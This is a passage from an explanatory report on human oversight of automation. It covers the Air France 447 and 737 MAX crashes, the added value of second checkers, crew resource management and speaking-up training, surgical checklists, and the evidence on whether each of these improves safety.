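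The stall warning was misleading in a different way. Its sensors are unreliable when little air flows past them, so engineers had made the system ignore them below 60 knots to avoid false alarms. The plane stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again. If he was judging his actions by the alarm, he would have concluded that raising the nose was right.

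Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend designing each signal so that others can't mask it and making changes from the normal state stand out. They revised their advice after practitioners used it to assess real designs, which is evidence that designers can apply it, but not that it prevents accidents.

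### Unclear command and independent sidesticks

The captain had implied that the pilot flying was his relief, but he had not said so in front of both copilots. The pilot monitoring had more than twice as many total flight hours as the pilot flying, more than five times as many on that type of plane, and a management job at the airline. In another inverted authority gradient, he soon took the lead, although nobody had formally given him command.

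He did notice the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. But he gave no target height or nose angle, and when the nose came down a little, he went back to diagnosing the fault. On a plane with linked control columns, he would probably have felt his colleague pulling back. The A330's sidesticks move independently, so he couldn't easily see or feel what his colleague was doing.

The independent sidesticks probably did more harm by hiding the movements that caused the stall than by allowing both copilots to steer at once later. The BEA's chronology places their simultaneous inputs about 40 seconds before impact, long after the stall began. It doesn't describe those inputs as opposite, although popular accounts often do. Airbus computers add the two inputs together, so opposite movements would partly cancel out.

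The captain knew even less about what was happening. When he returned, the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute but was still near its altitude when he left. His colleagues told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He needed to know what the plane had done in the previous 90 seconds, but neither man could explain it clearly.

The BEA also examined earlier flights that lost airspeed data during the cruise but ended safely. None of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Failing to follow the procedure or trust the warning therefore can't fully explain the crash. Unlike the earlier crews, this one pulled the nose up and kept it there.

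No one is certain why the pilot flying did so. He may have been startled, preoccupied with keeping the wings level, or trying to climb out of the cloud, as he had wanted to do earlier. He may also have thought the plane was flying too fast, since a message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, where even small movements of the controls can bring a plane close to a stall. The probes recovered quickly, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the plane was stalling and the crew had not recognised it.

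### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a different case, because pilots can't keep track of a function they don't know exists. The plane had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the crew, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

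Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms and the procedure for stopping them. When the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail, as the procedure required. But the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel far enough to correct the tail's position. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. Pilots need to be told about a function, but they also need a way to recover that works at the speed and height where the failure occurs.

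### Experiments on the cost of being out of the loop

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how relying on automation affects people's response when it fails. Volunteers navigated a simulated car trip with different amounts of computer help, from none to a system that made the navigation decisions itself. The computer then failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

Immediately after the automation failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working manually. They had noticed the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant. Those who had stayed involved in the decisions lost less understanding. This suggests that people understand information better when they use it, so keeping it on the screen isn't enough. But choosing a route is far simpler than flying an airliner, and the volunteers had little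 experience with the task.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, people did better on routine work and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. Both problems became most likely when the automation moved from helping people interpret information to choosing the action.

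Despite this trade-off, less automation isn't always better. In a hypothetical example, a crew performs 1,000 tasks, and the automation fails on ten.

| | Partial automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 990 routine tasks | 1%, or 9.9 | 0.5%, or about 5 |
| Errors on 10 tasks when it fails | 50%, or 5 | 80%, or 8 |
| Total errors | 14.9 | About 13 |
| Total if errors at failure count ten times as much | 59.9 | About 85 |

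High automation produces fewer errors, but it is the worse choice if the errors people make when it fails are much more serious.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the trade-off applies to complex professional work. They had licensed operators run a simulated nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation and didn't find the expected pattern. In a 2020 paper, they argued that findings from simpler laboratory tasks might not carry over to real control rooms. This is plausible, because professional operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues to help them when equipment fails.

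Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the trade-off. The degree of automation made little measurable difference overall, and if more automation didn't help with routine work, the study couldn't show whether such a benefit has a drawback. Small samples are also a problem in this kind of research. If automation worsened crews' responses to failure by half a standard deviation of the within-crew differences, an experiment that tested ten crews under both conditions would detect the effect only about 30 per cent of the time. Researchers would need 34 crews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

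The reply weakens the evidence against the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is as large in a control room as in a laboratory. A better test would need many professional crews and a failure they didn't expect. The BEA similarly noted that crews in pilot training usually know roughly which failures are coming and so aren't surprised by them. A particular failure can surprise each crew only once, so a convincing experiment would be slow and expensive.

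## What a second person adds as a check

All three pilots on Asiana Flight 214 missed the mode change that left their speed unprotected. Airlines, hospitals and factories assign a second person to a task hoping that one will catch what the other misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same problems and whether each becomes less careful because the other is there.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

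Suppose each of two people misses 10 per cent of problems. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same problem only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But people who share displays, training and assumptions are likely to miss the same things. If each person misses a proportion p of problems, and the correlation between their misses is r, the proportion that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

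| Checkers | Each person misses | Problems nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One careful person | 10% | 10% |
| Two, with independent misses | 10% | 1% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5, both less careful | 20% | 12% |

If the two people's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second person catches only 45 per cent of what the first one missed, instead of 90 per cent. If both people also relax, the pair can do worse than one careful person. This happens once each person misses more than about 17 per cent of problems, compared with about 32 per cent if their misses are independent.

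### Crews and individuals with the same automation

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second crew member reduces automation bias. They used the same simulated flight task and computer aid as in their 1999 experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The copilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also had multiplication problems to solve.

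According to Skitka, participants on average missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

If a person alone misses about 31 per cent of unannounced events, two people whose misses are independent should both miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement that big, but it could easily have missed one of half an event. The copilots also had to tell the pilot about anything they saw, and the results don't separate those who noticed nothing from those who noticed a problem and kept quiet.

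Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, published in 2001, and their two-person crews also made both kinds of error. The experiment had no pilots working alone for comparison, as Skitka points out, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot makes these errors rarer.

### Leaving the checking to someone else

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than alone.

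The same thing can happen when people monitor automation. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had participants check an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than individuals.

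A 25 per cent drop matters most when people are good at the task. Suppose someone working alone would find 80 per cent of failures. With a partner, each person would find 60 per cent, and together they would find 84 per cent if their misses were independent, only four percentage points more than one person alone. If someone working alone would find more than about 89 per cent, the pair would do worse than that person.

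Other participants in the same experiments, who expected feedback on their own performance, checked about as much as people working alone, and in pairs they found more failures than individuals did. An earlier experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people with a partner checked less unless they expected individual feedback.

### Checking one after the other

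Loafing is less of a problem when the second person works separately. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to look for the letter E in blurred images that imitated mammograms. Only a tenth of the images contained the letter. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were doing the first or second of two inspections.

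In the first experiment, second inspectors couldn't see the first inspector's results. Nobody appeared to loaf, and pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for individuals. Given the average scores of the first and second inspectors, pairs would have found about 73 per cent if their misses had been independent, so the misses were close to independent. This is partly because the partners worked separately, on unconnected computers, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

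Pairs also spent almost twice as long on each image in total, so the experiment can't show whether two people are better than one person with twice the time. Pairs raised more false alarms too, averaging 3.0 over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for individuals.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, then left out all nine remaining targets. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they found about as many of the nine targets as people working alone. The pairs' combined results were again much better than individuals' results.

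Cymek had found a stronger effect in an earlier study with Dietrich Manzey, in which participants checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less, though the pairs still found more defects than individuals did. The extra workload may explain the difference, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Some studies of real mammograms have found that a second reader detects slightly more cancers, while others have found no difference or many more false alarms.

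### A robot as the first checker

People may also search less carefully after a machine has checked something. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first. The robot had not really inspected them, but the marks attributed to it identified 91 of the 96 defects.

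Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent similar amounts of time and uncovered similar areas of the boards. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention to them. If so, a manager who records only how long an inspector spends on each board could miss the problem.

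The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students had also signed up for one of two differently named studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even if the effect is real, automation complacency could explain it, since the robot had been right for most of the session.

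The combination still worked well. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the two together would have caught about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with about 77 for a student working alone. But about 1.7 defects would have escaped, roughly twice the 0.8 that would have escaped if the students had searched as well as they did alone.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. According to Cymek, interview studies suggest that staff may feel less responsible when someone else is checking, skip the check when they are short of time, or defer to a senior colleague. These problems are plausible, but interviews can't show how many errors the checks miss.

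In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in an Australian hospital. The nurses usually carried out the required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of these were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Where the rules required a double-check, the researchers found no association between doing one and making fewer errors.

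When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, errors were less common. They may have paid more attention to a check they thought was necessary, but nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general.

A randomised simulation by Amanda Douglass and colleagues in 2018 gave more encouraging results. All the nurses assigned to double-check noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with about half of those assigned to a single check. But only about a third of the double-checking nurses noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with about a tenth of the single-checking nurses. A second nurse can find a wrong vial by rereading the label, but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. The experiment was small, and nurses in a simulation may check more thoroughly than they would on a busy ward.

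### What a second pilot does on ordinary flights

A second pilot does more than look for errors. One pilot can talk to controllers while the other flies, and either can take over if the other becomes ill. The 1971 experiment in which captains pretended to be incapacitated showed that this doesn't always work, but a pilot flying alone has nobody to take over.

The second pilot also catches mistakes that never lead to an accident. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a simulator test in which a pilot flying alone had to deal with a medical emergency in the cabin. The pilot first chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake after the second pilot returned from resting. A real flight like this would probably have ended with a normal landing and no accident report.

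One example can't show how often this happens. To find out, observers on ordinary flights would need to record each error, who noticed it, and whether the pilot who made it would probably have caught it anyway.

### Could automation replace the second pilot?

Rutten and colleagues studied a proposal from aircraft manufacturers to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the work to find out whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. It also considered a later step, in which one pilot would fly the whole route.

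Airlines can already let a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. The new proposal would leave one pilot alone for two hours or more. The researchers combined earlier studies, interviews and a survey with two simulator experiments. According to EASA, one of the experiments took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

Some of the results favoured the proposal. Pilots flying alone found their workload comfortable, though they reported being bored. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting when it began, but few crews took part, so the experiment could have missed a difference. The pilots also said it was hard to start working as a team again after the interruption.

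Replacing the second pilot's other contributions was harder. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's incapacitation. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors were not accurate enough to match the pilots, especially when the incapacitation was partial. A colleague can notice sweating or an illogical action and ask the pilot about it. The researchers thought aircraft systems could cross-check some predictable tasks, but found no replacement for cross-checking in general.

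The sleeping pilot is also a limited backup. People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and pilots in the experiments found it difficult to stay out of decisions during a fixed recovery period. A pilot who slept through a bad decision, such as the choice of airport, may be less committed to it but also knows less about what led to it. The captain of Air France Flight 447 had the same problem when he returned to the cockpit.

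In 2025 EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Its main concerns included cross-checks, incapacitation, fatigue, waking from sleep and toilet breaks. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further.

This is good evidence that nobody has yet shown automation can replace the second pilot, but it doesn't prove that automation can't. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of all the systems they planned to use, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those would work. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, whereas the Challenger engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe.

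EASA now plans to focus on bringing new cockpit technology to two-pilot flights. Airlines could use those flights to compare what the equipment detects with what the second pilot notices, which would provide some of the missing evidence about ordinary flights.

### How to make a second check useful

A second person is most useful as a check when they have a separate source of information. Two pilots who read the same faulty altimeter will agree on the wrong height, however careful they are. A nurse who recalculates a dose from the patient's records can catch an error that they might miss if they only reread the first calculation.

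People should also record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Military cadets who identified an object before receiving AI advice rarely switched to a wrong answer, although that experiment had no group that saw the advice first. In Cymek's two mammogram experiments, pairs made about the same total number of detections whether or not the second inspector saw the first inspector's marks. The case for hiding the first result is therefore stronger when people are busy with other tasks, as they were in the study with chemicals.

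Each person needs to be responsible for their own check. Feedback on individual performance can help, and it restored the benefit of a second person in the 2018 experiments. Such feedback may help professionals less, since Mosier and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable made no significant difference.

The team also has to decide what happens when the two people disagree. Suppose each independently misses 10 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe situations. If either person can stop the work, the team misses 1 per cent of hazards but stops unnecessarily in nearly 10 per cent of safe situations. If both must agree to stop, the team stops unnecessarily in 0.25 per cent of safe situations but misses 19 per cent of hazards.

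Requiring both people to agree makes sense when acting on a false alarm would do serious harm. For example, EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches made by AI before anyone acts on them. Letting either person stop the work is better when a missed hazard could be fatal and stopping is relatively safe, as when pilots abandon a landing and go around.

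## What team training, checklists and speaking rules achieve

The rule that either pilot can call off a landing means the junior pilot doesn't have to persuade the senior one first. Airlines and hospitals use several other tools to get warnings noticed, voiced and acted on, and team training usually combines a few of them. Researchers have plenty of evidence that people like this training, but much less evidence that it saves lives.

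### What people learn

Crew resource management courses teach people to share information, back each other up and repeat instructions to confirm them. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* describes the usual format as a lecture or group discussion followed by practice in a realistic simulation. An instructor then leads a debriefing, often with a video of the exercise, so that team members can compare their actions with how a well-coordinated team would act.

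Each tool targets a different part of the chain from cue to action.

| Tool | What people do | What it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and error management | Name likely hazards in advance and agree how to catch mistakes | Noticing and understanding |
| Standard callouts | Say set words whenever a reading passes a set limit | Noticing and voicing |
| Briefing that invites challenge | The leader explains the plan and its risks, then asks for objections | Voicing |
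| Juniors speaking first | The leader hears everyone else's opinion before giving one | Voicing |
| Graded assertiveness | Move in steps from a question to taking control | Voicing and heeding |
| Two-challenge rule | After two challenges without an adequate response, take over or call someone more senior | Heeding and acting |
| Stop-work authority | Anyone may halt the job without permission | Acting |

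Threat and error management grew out of Robert Helmreich's work with airlines in the 1990s. A threat is a hazard the crew didn't create, such as ice or a faulty gauge, and an error is the crew's own mistake. Crews try to avoid errors, catch the ones they make and limit the damage from any they miss. At Portland, a crew using this method might have named fuel as a threat as soon as they began circling, and agreed on a time to head for the airport whether or not the cabin was ready. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe crew training as one element of an organisation's strategy for managing error.

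Standard callouts make it less awkward to speak up, because a pilot who must say "airspeed" whenever the speed drops too low isn't accusing anyone of incompetence. But someone still has to remember to make the callout, and the trainee on Asiana Flight 214 didn't announce the mode he had selected.

Having juniors speak first should stop them from adjusting their answers to match the leader's. But it wouldn't have stopped the student pilots from becoming more willing to land as soon as they were paired with a captain, before they knew his choice.

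The two-challenge rule works differently in hospitals, because a nurse usually can't take over an operation and has to call another senior doctor instead. This helps less when the senior doctors are already in the room and absorbed in the same task, as they were in Elaine Bromiley's case. Stop-work authority goes further because it lets someone halt the work without anyone else's agreement. But people may still not use such authority, as when the first officer at Lubbock asked for permission to go around despite having the authority to do it.

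### From a question to taking control

Besco had wanted copilots to rehearse a series of steps for taking over. He later published a version called PACE, which stands for probing, alerting, challenging and emergency warning. The invented exchange below shows how the first officer at Lubbock might have used it.

She first asks, "Our speed is 125 knots. Is that what you want?" The captain, still looking at the circuit breakers, says it's fine. She states the danger: "We're 18 knots below the minimum for this ice." He tells her to keep descending. She then challenges the plan and says what she wants done: "Captain, we're close to a stall. We need to go around now." He says no. She answers, "I'm going around," applies full power and begins to climb.

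The captain has three chances to change his mind without losing control of the flight, and each time he hears a fact he may have missed. But the steps take time. If each step and its answer took five seconds, the first officer would start the climb 15 seconds after her first question. At Lubbock, the stick shaker had already sounded, so the first officer there would have done better to skip to the last step. People who learn the steps also need to learn when to skip some.

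Many hospitals teach a shorter version called CUS, in which the speaker says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue".

### Attitudes and knowledge

People usually enjoy the training and give better answers on questionnaires afterwards. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations. Participants rated the training about 4 out of 5 on average, and it had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. The researchers criticised evaluations for often omitting the data needed to calculate an effect.

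These results don't include accidents or injuries. Reported attitudes are also easy to change, because people who have just finished a course know which answers their instructors want. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published accounts of the training because its true impact, in aviation or elsewhere, had "yet to be determined".

*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes a New Zealand study in which cabin crew understood each other's roles in an emergency better after training. Sessions where flight attendants and pilots worked through emergencies together seemed especially helpful. Such training could help because some flight attendants keep quiet when they misunderstand when they are allowed to contact the pilots.

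People can become more willing to speak up without feeling any safer. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* summarises a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 85 operating-room staff to simulation or video training on hygiene. Staff liked the simulation much more and said they were more willing to speak up after it, but neither training significantly improved psychological safety.

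### Behaviour in simulators

Simulators provide better evidence because observers can count what people do. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) combined 51 articles on controlled experiments, not all of them in simulators, and found medium-sized improvements in both teamwork and performance. Training can also help people notice problems. *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions* (Haffner, Mahling and colleagues, 2017), a randomised simulation study, found that participants were better at recognising poor resuscitation after a brief course.

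Teaching people to challenge a colleague has been less successful. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on practising anaesthesiologists in Boston. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthesiologist each gave participants a reason to speak up. The workshop made no significant difference to speaking up in any of the three situations.

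The experiment was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit. If the workshop had raised the share who spoke up from 50 to 65 per cent, the experiment would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. It would have detected a rise to 80 per cent about three-quarters of the time, so a very large benefit is unlikely. In the debriefings, participants most often said they held back because they were uncertain about the problem. They also mentioned respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. A workshop can't do much about these reasons by providing better wording.

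A later trial, *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, offered more practice. It recruited students of respiratory therapy (the care of patients who need help breathing) at two Canadian colleges in 2022. All of them learned about CUS in class, and about half also played a computer simulation where they had to use it to persuade a doctor. In a live simulation about two weeks later, an anaesthetist kept trying to insert a breathing tube as the patient got worse. Students succeeded only if they challenged him clearly three times.

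Eighteen of the 23 students who had played the computer simulation succeeded (78 per cent), compared with 19 of the 27 who hadn't (70 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. About six months after the training, 56 per cent of each group succeeded in a different scenario, and only three students used any of the CUS wording.

Success rates differed much more between the colleges than between the training groups. At one college, 19 of 20 students succeeded in the first simulation, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. At the more successful college, an instructor had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of their course. Long mentoring may therefore work better than a single exercise, but the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the results, and the colleges could have differed in other ways.

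In the second simulation, a doctor broke sterile procedure three times, the last time by using an arterial line he had taken out of a rubbish bin. Some students looked straight at him as he did something wrong and later insisted they hadn't noticed. Nearly all of them knew the rule once someone described what had happened. More assertiveness wouldn't have helped them, just as it might not have helped the crew at Portland.

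Other results are mixed. Okuyama and colleagues found two studies in which interns and residents spoke up better after training, and three in which more people said they felt able to speak up. In a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, Weiss (2014) found that training helped nurses, but not residents, to speak up. Residents may have had more to lose, since supervisors influence their careers.

The contrast with general teamwork training makes sense. Repeating an instruction back to a colleague rarely offends anyone, so people may only need to learn the habit. Challenging a superior remains risky after the course if the superior hasn't changed.

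### Behaviour at work

Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, pointed out that hospital studies of such training rarely observed staff directly and often had weak designs. They planned a stronger test in Dutch intensive care units, comparing trained units with similar untrained ones for a year. Staff valued the course and reported handling errors more openly, but the results, published in 2016, showed no improvement in patient outcomes.

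Another weakness is the low quality of the available studies. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, a review of a decade of research, rated several evaluations of crew resource management C or D, the two lowest grades on its scale. Many measured only what staff thought of their own teamwork.

Hand hygiene would be a useful test of whether training changes behaviour at work, because lapses are frequent and clinicians are especially reluctant to mention them. In *U can't touch this*, a conference poster from Zurich, Grande, Knill and colleagues (2017) proposed using simulation to get staff to speak up about hand hygiene. A trial would need to measure whether staff then remind their colleagues on the wards, and whether those colleagues clean their hands more often.

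### Does healthcare team training reduce deaths?

Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) report the most optimistic figures in *Saving Lives*, which combined evaluations of healthcare team training. They found improvements of 0.37 to 0.89 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) in trainees' reactions, learning and behaviour at work, and in results for organisations and patients. The analysis covered 129 studies and 23,018 participants, according to a university press release, *Team-trained health care staff can reduce patient deaths by 15 percent* (Medical Xpress, 2016).

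The headline of that press release is probably a misunderstanding. Salas, Zajac and Marlow (2018), in *Transforming Health Care One Team at a Time*, report a 13 per cent fall in mortality, which they say they converted from an effect size. The conversion gives the share of an untrained group that would score below the average of a trained group. That share is 50 per cent if training has no effect and 63 per cent if the effect is about 0.33 standard deviations. The 13 per cent in their table is apparently the difference between the two.

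This is a difference in ranking, not a 13 per cent fall in deaths. Another common formula would convert the same effect to a fall of about 45 per cent in the odds of dying. The press release also claims that 19 per cent of trainees liked the training and the rest were neutral, which looks like the same mistake.

The underlying studies were also weak. According to Salas and colleagues, only 19 of the 146 evaluations used the strongest design, in which researchers measure a trained and an untrained group before and after the training. They cite another review in which only 3 per cent of measures concerned patient outcomes. The analysis did find that what people learned predicted later improvements, while how much they liked the course did not, so a hospital would learn more from testing its staff than from asking how satisfied they were.

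The best-known evidence on how team training affects deaths comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 of its hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that hadn't yet. The programme involved two months of preparation, a day of training and a year of follow-up coaching, and teams began using briefings, debriefings and checklists.

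| | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | At the end | Change in yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | 18% lower |
| Hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | 7% lower |

Hospitals that had been in the programme longer also improved more, as we would expect if the programme worked. But the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the untrained ones and ended at the same rate. They had more room to improve, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by matching similar hospitals, and still found a larger fall in the trained group. They couldn't rule out other differences, though, because they hadn't assigned hospitals at random. The study is reasonable evidence that the programme as a whole saved lives, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from people speaking up.

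### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team works through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some are technical, such as confirming that the patient has had antibiotics. Others are for communication, such as having team members introduce themselves by name and role, and having the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what worries them about the operation.

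In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent, after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. They compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months afterwards. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both changes could have been due to chance.

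The studies' methods may explain part of the difference. Both compared the same hospitals before and after adopting the checklist, so neither could fully separate its effect from that of other changes. But the hospitals in the first study had volunteered, had local project leaders and knew that researchers were collecting data, which could have made staff more careful. The Ontario data came from routine records, which probably missed many complications. Some Ontario hospitals may also have been using parts of the checklist before they officially adopted it.

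Another explanation is that some hospitals adopted the checklist in name only. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but staff can tick the boxes without stopping to talk. S. P. Pickering and colleagues observed 294 operations in UK hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87 per cent of them, but covered all the required information in only about 55 per cent of those checks. They attempted the final check in 9 per cent of operations.

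Ontario's low death rate also matters, probably because hospitals with few deaths already do most of what is on the checklist. In the first study, teams carried out all six of the basic safety measures that the researchers tracked for only 34 per cent of patients before they adopted the checklist, and for 57 per cent afterwards. The Ontario study did not have too few deaths to analyse. It covered over 200,000 operations, enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths of about 17 per cent. Its results are compatible with a fall of up to 20 per cent in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the first study.

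A trial in Norway suggests that the checklist can work in a wealthy country. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, which makes its effects easier to separate from those of other changes. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this could have been chance. A hospital can reasonably expect fewer complications if its teams use the checklist properly, but not a halved death rate just from making the form compulsory.

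### Training the listener

Most speaking-up courses train the junior person, who usually has the most to lose. Pack and colleagues argue that this puts too much responsibility on subordinates and leaves out the leaders who keep them quiet. After the simulations in which obstetricians made planned mistakes, staff said leaders were easier to approach if they spent time on the ward, thought aloud when unsure and discussed cases with the team afterwards. One resident said they wouldn't feel comfortable contacting an on-call doctor who had left the hospital.

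Thinking aloud is especially useful because it also shares information. A surgeon who says "I'm not sure this is the right vessel" tells everyone what to look at and makes it less awkward to disagree. But Pack and colleagues only interviewed people about these habits and didn't test whether leaders who adopted them heard more warnings.

The invented crew in the first section illustrates what training each side might achieve. That crew caught 31 per cent of warnings. It would catch 46 per cent if the junior spoke up nine times in ten, 39 per cent if the senior listened nine times in ten, and 59 per cent with both changes. Training seniors to listen would help more if juniors then spoke up more often because they expected a good response.

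Some evidence suggests that teaching leaders to listen would lead their teams to raise more concerns. The experiment in which a surgeon encouraged or discouraged students produced a much larger difference than the speaking-up workshops did, and Weiss also studied how leaders affect their teams by saying "we". But trials that test such training directly still seem to be rare, including between 2024 and 2026. Hospitals therefore have good reasons to try it, but little proof that it works.

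### Why the fall in airline accidents doesn't settle the matter

Supporters of team training in hospitals often point to aviation. *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, a study of orthopaedic surgery, notes that crew resource management is "widely credited" with making flying safer. Individual flights support this view. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost the hydraulic systems that move its controls, and the crew and an off-duty instructor used engine power to steer it to Sioux City, Iowa. The plane broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain credited the airline's crew training.

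Fatal accidents per flight had already fallen steeply in the 1960s, before this training existed, as airlines switched to more reliable jets. While introducing the training, airlines also installed equipment that warns of high ground and other aircraft. Simulators, navigation and weather forecasts improved too. The effects of these changes multiply, so it is easy to give one of them too much credit. In an invented example, better equipment cuts the accident rate from 10 to 5, better air traffic control cuts it to 3, and crew training cuts it to 2. The rate falls by 80 per cent in total, but training reduces it by only a third.

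The causes of accidents provide limited evidence on whether crew training works. Susan Baker and colleagues studied 558 mishaps on US airlines between 1983 and 2002. Mishaps involving poor interaction between crew members fell by 68 per cent, from 2.8 to 0.9 per 10 million flights, as we would expect if crew training worked. But mishaps in which pilots mishandled wind or runway conditions fell by 78 per cent, so mishaps involving poor crew interaction didn't fall more than those for which there were other remedies.

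Comparing airlines that adopted the training early with those that adopted it late would have been a better test, but such mishaps were too rare. Even before the improvement, there were fewer than three per 10 million flights, so an airline making 500,000 flights a year would have expected about one every seven years. By the late 1990s, US rules required airlines to provide the training, so no untrained airlines were left to compare.

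## When clinicians are advised by AI

Researchers can choose at random which doctors see AI advice and whether that advice is right. They can no longer run a similar comparison at airlines, which have no untrained crews left. In most of the medical trials, doctors diagnose patients from written cases while consulting a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Some trials measure how often doctors abandon their own judgement for a wrong AI answer, while others measure how much a right answer helps them.

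### Doctors trained to question ChatGPT

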